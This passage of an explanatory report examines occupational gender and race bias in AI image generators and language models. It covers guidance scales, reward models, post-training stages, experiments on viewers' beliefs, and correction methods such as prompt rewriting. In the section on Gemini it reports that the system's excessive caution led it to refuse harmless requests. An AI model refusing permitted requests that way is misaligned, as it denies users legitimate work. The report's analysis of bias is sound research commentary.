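logit(guided) = logit(empty prompt) + w × [logit(unguided) − logit(empty prompt)]

Here "unguided" is the share of women the model draws for a job at w = 1, and "empty prompt" is their share among the people it draws without any prompt. If women are 60% of the people drawn for an empty prompt, a guidance scale of 2 gives these results:

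| Women drawn without guidance | Women drawn with guidance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 91% |

Guidance exaggerates the contrast between jobs. It also shifts the evenly split job towards men, because it pushes each image away from what the model usually draws with an empty prompt. A model that draws more women than men without a prompt can therefore draw too many men when given one.

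Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found this pattern in working models. They combined 25 occupations that have US workforce figures with four prompt wordings, and compared the share of women at low and high guidance:

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority cases in which guidance added men | 75% | 96% |
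| Female-majority cases in which guidance added women | 71% | 40% |
| Share of women at which guidance made no difference | 61% | 63% |

In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance mostly exaggerated the gender contrast between jobs. In FLUX.2, the shift towards men was more prominent because guidance usually did not increase the share of women, even in female-majority jobs. When guidance in FLUX.2 did enlarge the majority, it added an average of 18 percentage points to male majorities and 13 to female ones.

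Kim and colleagues tested whether the empty prompt was responsible by making it more male. The share at which guidance made no difference fell to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2. The gap in how strongly guidance amplified male and female majorities fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3, but only from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2. This is good evidence that the empty prompt causes much of the asymmetry, though something else contributes in FLUX.2.

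But guidance doesn't account for most of the imbalance. In a test of 33 occupations, changing the guidance scale moved FLUX.2's share of women by an average of 15.9 points. At the worst setting for each job, the share was an average of 44.3 points from an even split, so even at the best settings the average distance must have been at least 28 points. Some of that distance reflects real differences between jobs, but the imbalance was there before guidance had much effect.

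The pattern in an audit's results also depends on the unguided model. Girrbach and colleagues found more exaggerated contrast in older Flux models than in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, whereas guidance alone produced more of a shift towards men in FLUX.2.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers can also use human preferences to shape an image generator's output. People compare pictures, and a program called a reward model learns from their choices to predict which pictures people will prefer. Developers use its scores to select training pictures, tune the generator or choose among its outputs. If people prefer pictures of doctors who match their expectations, this process could make such pictures more common.

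Reward models seem to have learned occupational stereotypes. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested widely used reward models on prompts that named a job, paired with pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. Scores tended to be higher for men in male-dominated jobs and for women in female-dominated ones. Men still scored higher in many female-majority jobs, but women didn't score higher in male-majority jobs. Choosing pictures by these scores would probably exaggerate the gender contrast between jobs and shift the selection towards men. The effect was weaker when the pictures included cues such as uniforms and workplaces.

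In another experiment, they found starting noise that led a generator to draw, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the score from a reward model. Software labelled the person's race before and after. With the reward model HPS, 89% of the people first labelled non-White were labelled White afterwards, compared with 76% with another reward model, ImageReward, and 36% with CLIP. People first labelled White almost always kept that label.

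Drift of the unusual starting noise back towards the generator's default is unlikely to explain the result alone, because non-White people mostly kept their labels when Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the noise to lower the scores instead. The labels are a bigger concern, because the labelling software used CLIP, and HPS is a tuned version of CLIP. Raising an HPS score could therefore change details that affect the label more than they affect what a person sees. Having people label a sample of the pictures would show how often this happened.

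This experiment changed only the starting noise for single pictures, whereas preference tuning changes the generator itself, using many prompts at once. We might expect tuning to shift images in the same direction, but we can't infer from the 89% figure by how much. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) studies tuning more directly, tracing gender and ethnicity biases from people's choices through reward models to video generators.

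Preference tuning could also affect how workers look. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) examines the effect of attractiveness on reward scores and cites research in which pictures with negative expressions received lower scores. This might help explain why many generated workers are young and smiling. Testing this would require comparing pictures of the same jobs from one generator before and after preference tuning.

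### Four stages of one language model

Researchers have made a comparison of this kind for a language model, because the Allen Institute for AI released versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. Gadhia and colleagues collected their stories about workers from four of these versions, called checkpoints, and estimated how each stage of post-training changed the odds of a female character, compared with the base model:

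| Checkpoint | What the model had learned from | Odds of a female character relative to the base model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Large text collections | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) |
| After preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) |
| After reinforcement learning | Tasks that a program can check | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) |

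Multiplying the odds of a character being a woman by 3.14 would raise the share of women from 50% in the base model to 76%, or from 20% to 44%.

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that each stage increased the odds further, but the three intervals overlap widely, so the order of the later stages is uncertain. Some of the larger jump, from the base model to the first tuned version, could come from a change in the prompt's wording. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so it received an introduction to continue, ending in words such as "The carpenter is". The tuned versions received an instruction to write the story.

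Post-training probably didn't create the shift towards women either. The base model already over-represented women in nearly all the jobs Gadhia and colleagues considered. Yet GPT-2 XL, which also had no post-training of this kind, wrote mostly about men. Differences in training text could explain the contrast. For example, newer web text may include many stories written by chatbots that favour female characters, but the study didn't test this.

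The statistical model estimates one effect per stage across all jobs, so it can detect a uniform shift but not whether post-training widened or narrowed the differences between jobs. Gadhia and colleagues cite Thaler and colleagues, who found that the base version of an earlier OLMo model amplified gender associations from its training text and that instruction tuning partly reduced the imbalance. Comparisons with training text have the same problem that Seshadri and colleagues found in captions.

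The supervised fine-tuning data do not easily explain the shift. Across about 2.1 million examples, female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7% more common than male ones, a very small difference compared with odds that more than doubled. Most mentions of the 15 jobs were also associated with men, which would suggest a shift toward men instead.

Counting words could still miss the cause, because a few thousand stories with female main characters might influence the model's stories more than pronouns scattered through millions of other answers. Gadhia and colleagues audited only the fine-tuning data, so data from later training stages could also have contributed. Retraining the model without selected groups of examples would be a stronger test than counting words.

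Saying in the request that the worker had been to university roughly doubled the odds of a female character. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, reduced those odds. An audit of the same model could therefore find a larger shift towards women at a low temperature than at a high one.

When the prompt did state the worker's gender, post-training made stories about men much more varied in content but hardly changed the variety of stories about women. By the study's measure, the base model's stories about women were 0.2 standard deviations more varied than its stories about men, but after the final stage they were about 0.5 less varied. Counting male and female characters would not reveal this difference.

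The job also affected how favourably the stories presented a worker. Gadhia and colleagues scored the stories with a classifier for "regard", or how a text portrays a person's social standing. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, teachers scored highest and mechanics lowest, and the difference between them was about ten times the gender difference in the base model. The study didn't compare the scores with public opinion, so it doesn't show that the model undervalues mechanics. The prompt also asked for the worker's challenges, and the classifier may give low scores to stories about hardship.

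### Bias that might not appear in the output

Post-training could teach a model to avoid stereotyped answers without removing the associations behind them. The dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues support this possibility, since GPT-4 described African Americans positively when asked about them directly.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations inside three small downloadable models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Fuentes and Mueller wrote one set of sentences in which the user sounds like an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which the user sounds like a beginner. They averaged the lists for each set and subtracted the beginner average from the expert one. This gave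 them a direction in the model's internal space that separates experts from beginners, and they scored the user's apparent expertise by the prompt's position along it.

The expertise direction affects what the models produce. Adding it to their internal numbers made answers to work questions harder to read, as we might expect when a model treats the user as an expert. In a test with 111 résumés for an IT job, the smaller Gemma model recommended hiring 50% of candidates. This rose to 75% when Fuentes and Mueller added the direction and fell to 25% when they subtracted it. Naming a relevant occupation also raised the expertise score, so the score seems to capture something about competence. The score worked less well for Llama, where rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones.

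The researchers then added phrases such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm Black" to the questions. They write that race and gender changed the expertise score even when the difficulty of the answers stayed about the same, and they conclude that tests of a model's output underestimate bias. But the caption of the figure with these results reports no significant differences by gender or race. The paper also contradicts itself about the hiring test. The main text says that internal signals differed between groups, while the appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores or hiring rates.

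The reported differences don't follow a consistent stereotype either. The smaller Gemma model gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger one gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Some differences were larger within particular occupations, but a study that compares many groups, jobs and models will find some large gaps by chance.

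The evidence is stronger for income. People who described themselves as high-income tended to get more complex answers than those who said they were low-income, and instruction tuning appears to have introduced this gap. The gap is visible in the answers, so it isn't an example of hidden bias. The study offers a useful way to search for hidden associations between demographic groups and competence, but its statistics don't establish that these models have them for race or gender.

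## Do generated images of workers change what people believe?

Looking at skewed pictures of workers shifts what people believe about a job, at least for a few minutes and usually by a small amount. The larger worry is that generated pictures affect real decisions, such as whom a manager hires or which careers a teenager considers. There is much weaker evidence that the change in belief lasts or is strong enough to alter what people do. Nearly all the experiments measure beliefs about who does a job, not about who should do it.

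### Experiments with generated pictures

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. On each of 100 trials, their 100 participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group viewed fractal patterns. Both groups then repeated the task.

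| Person picked | Saw generated managers: before | After | Saw fractals: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

Picks of White men rose by 5.8 percentage points in the first group and fell by 1.1 in the control group, a difference of about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be trivial or fairly large. The pictures seem to have influenced judgements of both gender and race, since picks of men of any race rose from 54% to 58% and picks of White people rose from 47% to 53%.

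Glickman and Sharot report that men make up 44.3% of US financial managers, so white women are probably the largest of the six groups in that job. Yet participants seldom picked them, either before or after seeing the pictures.

Participants knew that an AI system had made the pictures, and they answered straight after seeing them. Some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and answered accordingly. Glickman and Sharot got the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task, but they say more research is needed on how long the effect lasts.

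AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, asked people for percentages, which is a more direct measure of belief. Participants saw six generated faces of workers in one job and then estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men, or are White:

- For the question about men, the jobs were accountant, maths scientist and tailor, and the pictures showed either six men or three men and three women.
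- For the question about White people, the jobs were chef, dietitian and journalist, and the pictures showed either six White people or one person from each of six racial groups.

For comparison, 135 other people answered each question without seeing any pictures. The mixed pictures lowered estimates of both the share of men and the share of White people. The all-male pictures raised the estimated share of men, but the all-White pictures had no significant effect on the estimated share of White people. AlDahoul and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

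Participants had to note the age, gender and race of each person in the pictures before giving an estimate, which probably made them pay more attention to demographics than someone scrolling past an advertisement would. AlDahoul and colleagues also treat a lower estimate as a less biased one, which isn't always right. Only one in six people in the racially mixed pictures was White. That is almost certainly far below the real share in these American jobs, so the pictures could have made some participants' estimates less accurate.

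Attributing the pictures to an AI system rather than an artist made no significant difference, which suggests that labelling generated pictures would do little to reduce their influence. Telling people about a model's bias might do more. In *GLEaN* (2026), people trusted AI outputs about 0.6 standard deviations less after seeing a summary of an image model's biases. But the experiment measured beliefs about AI, not about jobs, so it doesn't show that distrust makes the pictures people see later less influential.

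### Experiments with image search

More of the evidence comes from image search, which shows people pictures that others have published. In the 2015 experiment by Kay and colleagues, altered search results had a weight of about 7% in people's later estimates of the share of women in a job. *Representativeness and face-ism* describes this as a shift in perceptions of about 7%, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. If someone thought a job was 30% women and saw results with 70% women, a 7% weight would move their estimate to about 33%.

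*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pictures influence people more than text does. In March 2022, the researchers had 423 Americans search Google and upload what they found. One group looked for pictures of occupations, another for written descriptions of occupations in Google News, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated 22 occupations on a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male), and the first two groups rated each occupation just after uploading a picture or description of it.

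Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 further from the middle of the slider than ratings in either of the other groups, which is 3% of the slider's two-unit length. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. Reading about jobs had no detectable effect compared with searching for apples, probably because many of the written descriptions didn't mention gender.

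People who uploaded a description that mentioned gender gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale (0.35 away) than people who uploaded a picture of a man or a woman (0.41 away). Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that pictures are more powerful than text even when both are gendered. This comparison is less secure than the main result because participants chose what to upload, and people with strong stereotypes may have been more likely to choose a picture that matched those stereotypes.

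The main result is that searching for images exaggerated the gender differences people saw between jobs. But like other scores that measure distance from an even split between men and women, this one can't show whether beliefs shifted towards men overall.

There is little evidence that the effect lasts. Guilbeault and colleagues tested people again three days later, but only with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words for men with science and words for women with the arts. By then, only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group. But the picture and text groups hadn't differed significantly even on the first day (p = 0.09), and the test didn't cover particular occupations. The researchers call the implicit results suggestive. They didn't repeat the slider ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether people still thought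 of models as more female three days later.

### From beliefs to choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested whether pictures affect hiring decisions. They used four jobs that few Americans know, including peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gemstone cutter). For each job, 130 participants saw a page of search-style pictures in which either 90% or 50% of the people were men, then chose between a male and a female applicant.

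The test statistics imply that participants chose the woman about 64% of the time after seeing the evenly split pictures and 39% of the time after seeing the mostly male ones. The difference is very large, but participants knew almost nothing about the job beyond the pictures, whereas a manager hiring an accountant has met accountants and has the applicants' CVs. Shortly before choosing, participants also said whether a peruker was more likely to be a man or a woman, and some may have wanted their choice to be consistent with that answer.

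Most participants assumed from the start that a peruker would be a man, and the mostly male pictures didn't significantly strengthen that belief. The evenly split pictures raised the proportion who expected a woman from about 39% to 58%. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male pictures did shift beliefs toward men, but pictures with 70% women shifted them about three times as far toward women.

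These results, like the null result for all-White pictures, suggest that pictures influence people more when they contradict a stereotype than when they confirm it. If so, a generator that draws only male surgeons may contribute to the stereotype mainly by depriving people of pictures that would weaken it.

An experiment with text suggests otherwise. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose character traits to describe strangers from their faces, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI system. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the advice. Stereotyped advice made people's choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted stereotypes reversed the bias but was less influential. The choices concerned personality, not jobs, and people could see the advice as they made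 them.

In an experiment with 459 Americans, part of their 2025 study of age, Guilbeault and colleagues also found that googling pictures of familiar occupations strengthened age-related gender bias in people's beliefs and hiring preferences. As in the wig-maker experiment, participants made no real hiring decisions.

*Gender representation begets gender representation* (Lourenco, Novick and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 399 people saw an invented job advertisement stating that either 75% of the employees were men or 75% were women. Judging by the test statistic, women's interest in the job was about 0.8 standard deviations higher when most employees were women, while men were about equally interested either way. In a larger experiment with 991 people, interest also depended on the size of the majority.

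In Emory News' *Gender representation key to women's job interest, study suggests* (2026), Lourenco describes representation as "perhaps a primary reason women decide whether to enter a particular occupation". This claim goes well beyond the experiments, in which people rated imaginary advertisements and nobody applied for a job. The advertisements also stated the gender percentages and contained no generated pictures. The results support the idea that the share of women people believe a job has affects women's interest in it, but they don't show whether generated images change that belief.

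That link allows a rough estimate of how generated pictures might affect women's interest. Lourenco and colleagues compared workplaces that differed by 50 percentage points in their share of women. If seeing skewed pictures lowered a woman's estimate of that share by 5 points, and her interest changed in proportion, her interest would fall by about 0.08 standard deviations. That drop would be hard to notice in one person but could matter across millions, especially if repeated viewing adds to the effect. None of these experiments tested repeated viewing over months or years.

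They also didn't test children, who have had less contact with real workers and might be easier to influence. An article by Walsh for the University of California suggests that online pictures may give children biased ideas about occupations, and Glickman and Sharot raise a similar concern, but both claims are speculative.

The closest evidence on young people concerns the wording of job titles. *Can gender-fair language modify vocational representations?* tested whether gender-fair titles change how adolescents see the people in a job. The effects were small and not statistically significant, while the stereotype of the job itself strongly affected how warm they thought its workers were. Pictures might still influence adolescents, since a picture shows a worker's gender much more plainly than a job title does.

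### The feedback loop

Some researchers argue that these effects could reinforce themselves. A model learns from pictures and text that reflect society's imbalances, and its output exaggerates them. People who see the output become more biased, and then make decisions and publish material that the next model learns from.

Vlasceanu and Amodio offer evidence for the first step. They searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 52 countries and found more pictures of men in countries with greater gender inequality. Inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. This correlation doesn't prove that inequality caused the difference.

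Glickman and Sharot tracked a bias as it passed from people to a neural network and back to other people, using a task unrelated to jobs. People looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. When new participants saw the network's answers after giving their own, their rate of "sad" judgements rose from 50% to an average of 56%, and to 61% in the last round. Participants who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased.

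The network exaggerated the bias because its training answers were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a three-point bias added, its bias stayed at three points, but when they used random answers with the same bias, it chose "sad" every time. A network that can't predict individual cases is right most often if it always gives the most common answer, much as a language model may give every worker in a job the same gender.

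But the researchers didn't complete the loop, because they didn't train a second network on the new participants' answers. They describe the result as a snowball effect, and whether a bias really keeps growing depends on how strong each step is. A simple formula shows why:

new error = old error × [1 + w(a − 1) − v]

Here, a is the model's error divided by people's error, w is the fraction of the way people move from their own belief towards what the model shows them, and v is the fraction of their error that real-life experience corrects in the meantime. People's error grows only if w(a − 1) is greater than v.

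If a model doubles people's error and people move 7% of the way towards its output, as in the image-search experiment by Kay and colleagues, the error grows by 7% per round without any correction. It would shrink if experience corrected more than 7% of it per round. The face-judging network multiplied people's error by five, so with the same 7% movement, experience would have to correct more than 28%. None of these experiments measured that correction, so they don't establish that errors in beliefs about jobs would keep growing.

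Real-life experience seems to keep beliefs fairly close to the facts. When Lourenco and colleagues asked 96 Americans to estimate the share of women in various occupations, the average estimates for 60 occupations correlated with the real shares at 0.89. As with the models, a high correlation doesn't rule out that people exaggerate the differences between jobs.

Online pictures also closely match what people already believe. Across 2,986 occupations and other social roles, Guilbeault and colleagues found that Google Images results were more male than public opinion by only 0.025 on the two-unit scale. Pictures this close to existing beliefs can do little to change them, although they may have helped to form them. Generators with a strong male default could have more influence. Recent language models, however, write too many female characters, which would push beliefs the other way.

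### Could a model change how people value a job?

In the experiments described here, people didn't rate a job's prestige or social value before and after seeing a model's rating, so the results can't show whether, for example, GPT-4's unusually high ratings of chatbot trainers would raise its users' opinion of that job.

AI output seems likely to have some influence on what people believe. In the face-judging task, people changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI system disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. A model might have the most influence on ratings of unfamiliar jobs, because people have no settled opinion of them, and several of GPT-4's largest errors were about new digital jobs. To test this, researchers could ask people to rate a list of jobs, show some participants a model's scores and others altered scores, and have everyone rate the jobs again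 a few weeks later.

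## Can the depictions be corrected, and towards what target?

Users and developers can change who appears in generated pictures of workers, often without retraining the model. Getting a specific mix of people is much harder. In a pilot test of five generators, requests for diversity often replaced one uniform set of workers with another. People also disagree about what mix a correction should aim for.

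### Changing the prompt

Users can ask for a female electrician, and generators usually comply, as Seshadri and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion. But this doesn't change the pictures people get when they type "an electrician" and accept the first result.

Describing the work instead of naming the job can help a little, as it did in the nine-language audit. In *BAFIS*, prompts that described the work or asked for a group of workers gave more even gender splits than direct job titles in all five models, but every model was still further from an even split than chance would explain.

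A provider can rewrite all users' prompts before the image model receives them. OpenAI began doing this in July 2022 for DALL·E 2 requests that mentioned people without giving their race or gender, according to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026). In December 2023, a researcher extracted instructions for OpenAI's language model to specify people's gender and ancestry when describing a picture, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". That rule was no longer in the instructions a month later.

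With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT added details about people only when the prompt left them open. OpenAI scored how well different versions of the rewriting step did this. The scores only have meaning relative to each other:

| Instructions to ChatGPT | One rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 |
| Tuned for more diverse people | 64.0 | 75.3 |

Tuning the instructions added about three points, while a second rewrite added about eleven. OpenAI launched the product with the tuned instructions but without the second rewrite, partly to avoid slowing it down, so users got a weaker correction than the best one OpenAI had tested.

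Rewriting also has side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. A description of one person could also affect how another was depicted. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ancestry.

Popular AI also describes a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on that task. The figure is for rewriting in general, not diversity instructions, but it shows that rewriting can hinder users who know exactly what they want. OpenAI's programming interface returns the rewritten prompt, so developers can at least check what was added.

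### Steering the picture and scoring the result

Fair Diffusion, a 2023 method by some of the researchers who later ran the nine-language audit, adjusts an image while the model is generating it. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to target chosen demographic ratios without retraining the model.

Ordinary guidance already pushes each step of a diffusion model towards the prompt. Fair Diffusion adds another push, for example towards women and away from men. In simplified form,

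prediction = empty + w × (job − empty) + s × (female − male)

where each word in the formula stands for the model's prediction with that prompt, w is the guidance scale and s is the strength of the extra push. A negative s pushes towards men. To aim for 40% women, the software would push towards women in a random 40% of pictures and towards men in the rest.

This method lets an operator set a numerical target for each job, but it requires access to the model's internal steps, so customers of a closed commercial service can't apply it themselves. The push must also be strong enough to overcome the model's own tendency. That tendency varies with the guidance scale, so a push that works at one setting may miss the target at another.

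Another approach is to check finished pictures for bias and try again. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2025) present FairCritic, a system in which a language model does this check and sends corrections back to the image generator. They report near-perfect fairness on their own test, in which each picture shows two people. The result is promising, but the system may do less well on other prompts.

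Any system of this kind inherits the errors of the program that scores the pictures. If that program were FairFace, with the error rates given earlier, a system that adjusted the prompt until FairFace classified 50% of the people as women would actually produce 56% women. If the target were 90% women, as it might be for nurses, the system could never reach it, because FairFace misclassifies too many women as men.

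### Five models, with and without a request for diversity

Raza and colleagues tested what happens when a user asks for diversity. For each of five occupations (chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete), they wrote a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and a version with explicit diversity instructions. They generated ten pictures per prompt with each of five models, about 500 in total. At least two people labelled every picture.

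Averaging the published percentages over the five jobs gives these results, with the neutral prompt first and the diversity prompt second:

| Model | Women | Average distance from an even gender split | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% → 72% | 22 → 30 points | 4% → 16% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 58% → 84% | 32 → 38 points | 66% → 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% → 60% | 31 → 30 points | 76% → 42% |
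| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% → 78% | 50 → 36 points | 66% → 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% → 82% | 50 → 48 points | 68% → 8% |

The diversity instructions raised the overall share of women from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split stayed at about 37 points. With ten pictures per prompt, a model with no gender preference would average about 12 points by chance. The instructions often changed which gender was in the majority without making the pictures of a job more varied.

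Some of the changes were total. Grok-2 drew only men as chief executives and software engineers with the neutral prompts, and only women with the diversity prompts. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's ten nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian.

The models seem to have treated "diversity" mainly as a request for women and people of colour, whatever the job. On average, women rose from 12% to 73% of the software engineers depicted, while they make up about 20% of real American software developers. But the models added few men to jobs where men are scarce. Women remained 92% of teachers, and three of the five models drew only female nurses with both prompts. Imagen was the exception, as women fell from 100% to 40% of its nurses.

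These reversals may happen because a picture of one person can't be diverse. A model that makes each picture separately can't balance a woman in one with a man in the next, so it may show someone from an under-represented group every time. Software that picks the attributes at random before each picture, as Fair Diffusion does, avoids this problem, and so does asking for a group. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, men were 79% of the people in single-person pictures but 56% in group pictures, and every group prompt produced both men and women.

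Raza and colleagues call their study a pilot, and its figures for single jobs are very uncertain. With ten pictures of a job, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points. Some published percentages, such as 29% and 43%, aren't possible with ten pictures, so a few results probably rest on only seven. None of FLUX.1-dev's changes in gender is clearly larger than chance could produce, but the largest reversals in the study are too big for chance to explain.

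DALL·E 3's results for neutral prompts are also strange. On average, 84% of the people it drew were Asian, whereas 90% of those in OpenAI's test of the model were White. Automatic rewriting may have altered the neutral prompts, in which case the pilot compared one correction of DALL·E 3 with another instead of with uncorrected output.

### What human judges preferred

A correction is more likely to last if people like the results. Visitors to the *BAFIS* website saw up to four pictures from each of two models for the same prompt, and chose which model did better on bias, on image quality and on matching the prompt. They could also call a tie or reject both. They judged 459 pairs over a month.

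The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. These are the ratings from the more stable of the two calculations:

| Model | Bias (higher is better) | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 1114 | 868 |
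| Midjourney v6.1 | 1024 | 1042 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1010 | 971 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 952 | 1176 |
| Playground v2.5 | 900 | 943 |

By these ratings, judges would prefer DALL·E 3 to FLUX.1-dev about 72% of the time on bias, but would prefer FLUX.1-dev about 85% of the time on quality. A company that chose its generator by image quality alone would have picked one of the two models that judges rated worst for bias. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that reducing bias makes pictures worse. The researchers suspect that judges preferred FLUX.1-dev because its pictures looked more like photographs.

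DALL·E 3's lead on bias came from the German prompts. With English prompts it was 11 points behind Midjourney, effectively a tie. DALL·E 3 automatically translates German prompts into English and expands them, so this rewriting may partly explain its lead.

We can't tell from the votes which target people want. *BAFIS* defines bias by comparing the mix of people with "existing societal expectations". One judge might expect nurses to be mostly women, while another might think that half should be men. Four pictures are also too few to judge a proportion from, though they are enough to notice that everyone looks the same. The ratings are therefore better evidence that people dislike uniformity than that they prefer a particular mix.

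### When the prompt already fixes the facts

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini assistant's ability to generate images of people. It had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where that was inappropriate. Google called some results "embarrassing and wrong", as Popular AI recounts, and said excessive caution had also made the system refuse harmless requests.

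The best-known errors involved historical figures. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, criticizes "one major AI model", evidently Gemini, for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order blames training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google said a reasonable aim had gone wrong in some contexts. By both accounts, the company had introduced the correction deliberately.

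Before correcting a depiction, a system has to work out what the prompt leaves open. A prompt for "a doctor" doesn't specify the person's race or gender, but a job title with a place and a date can settle both, as naming the Founding Fathers does. Every US Supreme Court justice in 1900 was a white man, so a system that varied the justices' race or gender in a picture of that court would repeat Gemini's mistake with the Founding Fathers.

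OpenAI tests its image models with prompts that should always give the same demographic result. GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected result 97% of the time, and DALL·E 3's did 92% of the time. Groups that are mixed but uneven are harder to depict. Most American doctors in 1950 were men, but some were women, so both an all-male set of pictures and an evenly split one would be misleading.

### What OpenAI aims for

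In its March 2025 document, OpenAI says that a model should fill in unspecified details with a range of possibilities that fit the context, without always choosing the most common group. If users specify who should appear, the model should follow their instructions. OpenAI eventually aims to adapt pictures to the user's location when the prompt doesn't specify who should appear.

OpenAI also plans to use its entropy score as a key measure of progress. The score is highest when shares are equal, which the written policy does not adopt as a target.

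GPT-4o's images differed from DALL·E 3's more on race than on gender. The share of white people fell from 90% to 67%, and the share of Black people rose from almost none to 19%. The share of men fell by only seven points. OpenAI said it would add more diverse examples to post-training to improve the results.

It's unclear whether OpenAI still follows this policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the later card for Images 2.5 don't mention demographic defaults. In an informal check in April 2026, described in Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, ChatGPT responded to neutral prompts by drawing the doctor and the chief executive as white men and the nurse as a young white woman. The check is too small to establish the current defaults, but it gives no sign that the old ones have gone.

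### Which target?

When a prompt doesn't specify a worker's demographics, a developer could have the model match the makeup of the national workforce, show every group equally often, vary the people without a quota, infer what fits the user's context, or ask the user.

**Matching the workforce** lets outsiders check a model's output against published figures, and developers don't have to decide what society should look like. But it also carries today's imbalances into pictures that people may still be using in ten years. An accurate overall mix can also look like a stereotype to each user. If 4% of construction labourers are women, someone who makes five pictures of a labourer with an accurate model has an 82% chance of seeing no women. For nurses, the chance of seeing no men is about 50%.

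A product used around the world also has no single workforce to match. *BAFIS* found that four of its five models drew fewer men in technical and engineering jobs than German employment statistics suggest, while several audits using American figures found too many. The models and job categories differed between these studies, but a correction based on American figures could be wrong for Germany.

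**Equal shares** treat every group alike and don't require labour statistics. They would also produce many pictures that contradict stereotypes, and these seem to influence beliefs more than pictures that confirm stereotypes. The main objection is that equal shares misinform, because someone who saw as many female chief executives as male ones might conclude that women had already achieved equality in business.

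One viewing would probably mislead people only slightly. Suppose someone correctly believes that 13% of nurses are men, then sees pictures in which half are. If that person gave the pictures the 7% weight that Kay and colleagues found for image search, the estimate would rise to about 16%. Repeated viewing might have a larger effect.

For race, an equal split also depends on the list of groups. White people would be a third of the workers if the list had three groups and a sixth if it had six, so choosing the list is much like choosing a quota.

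**Variation without a quota** avoids claiming that any exact mix is right. It addresses the most obvious fault, a model that draws the same kind of person every time. But it is hard to know how much variation is enough. Under one of OpenAI's measures, a prompt counts as varied if 20 pictures include at least one person outside the most common group, so 19 men and one woman would pass.

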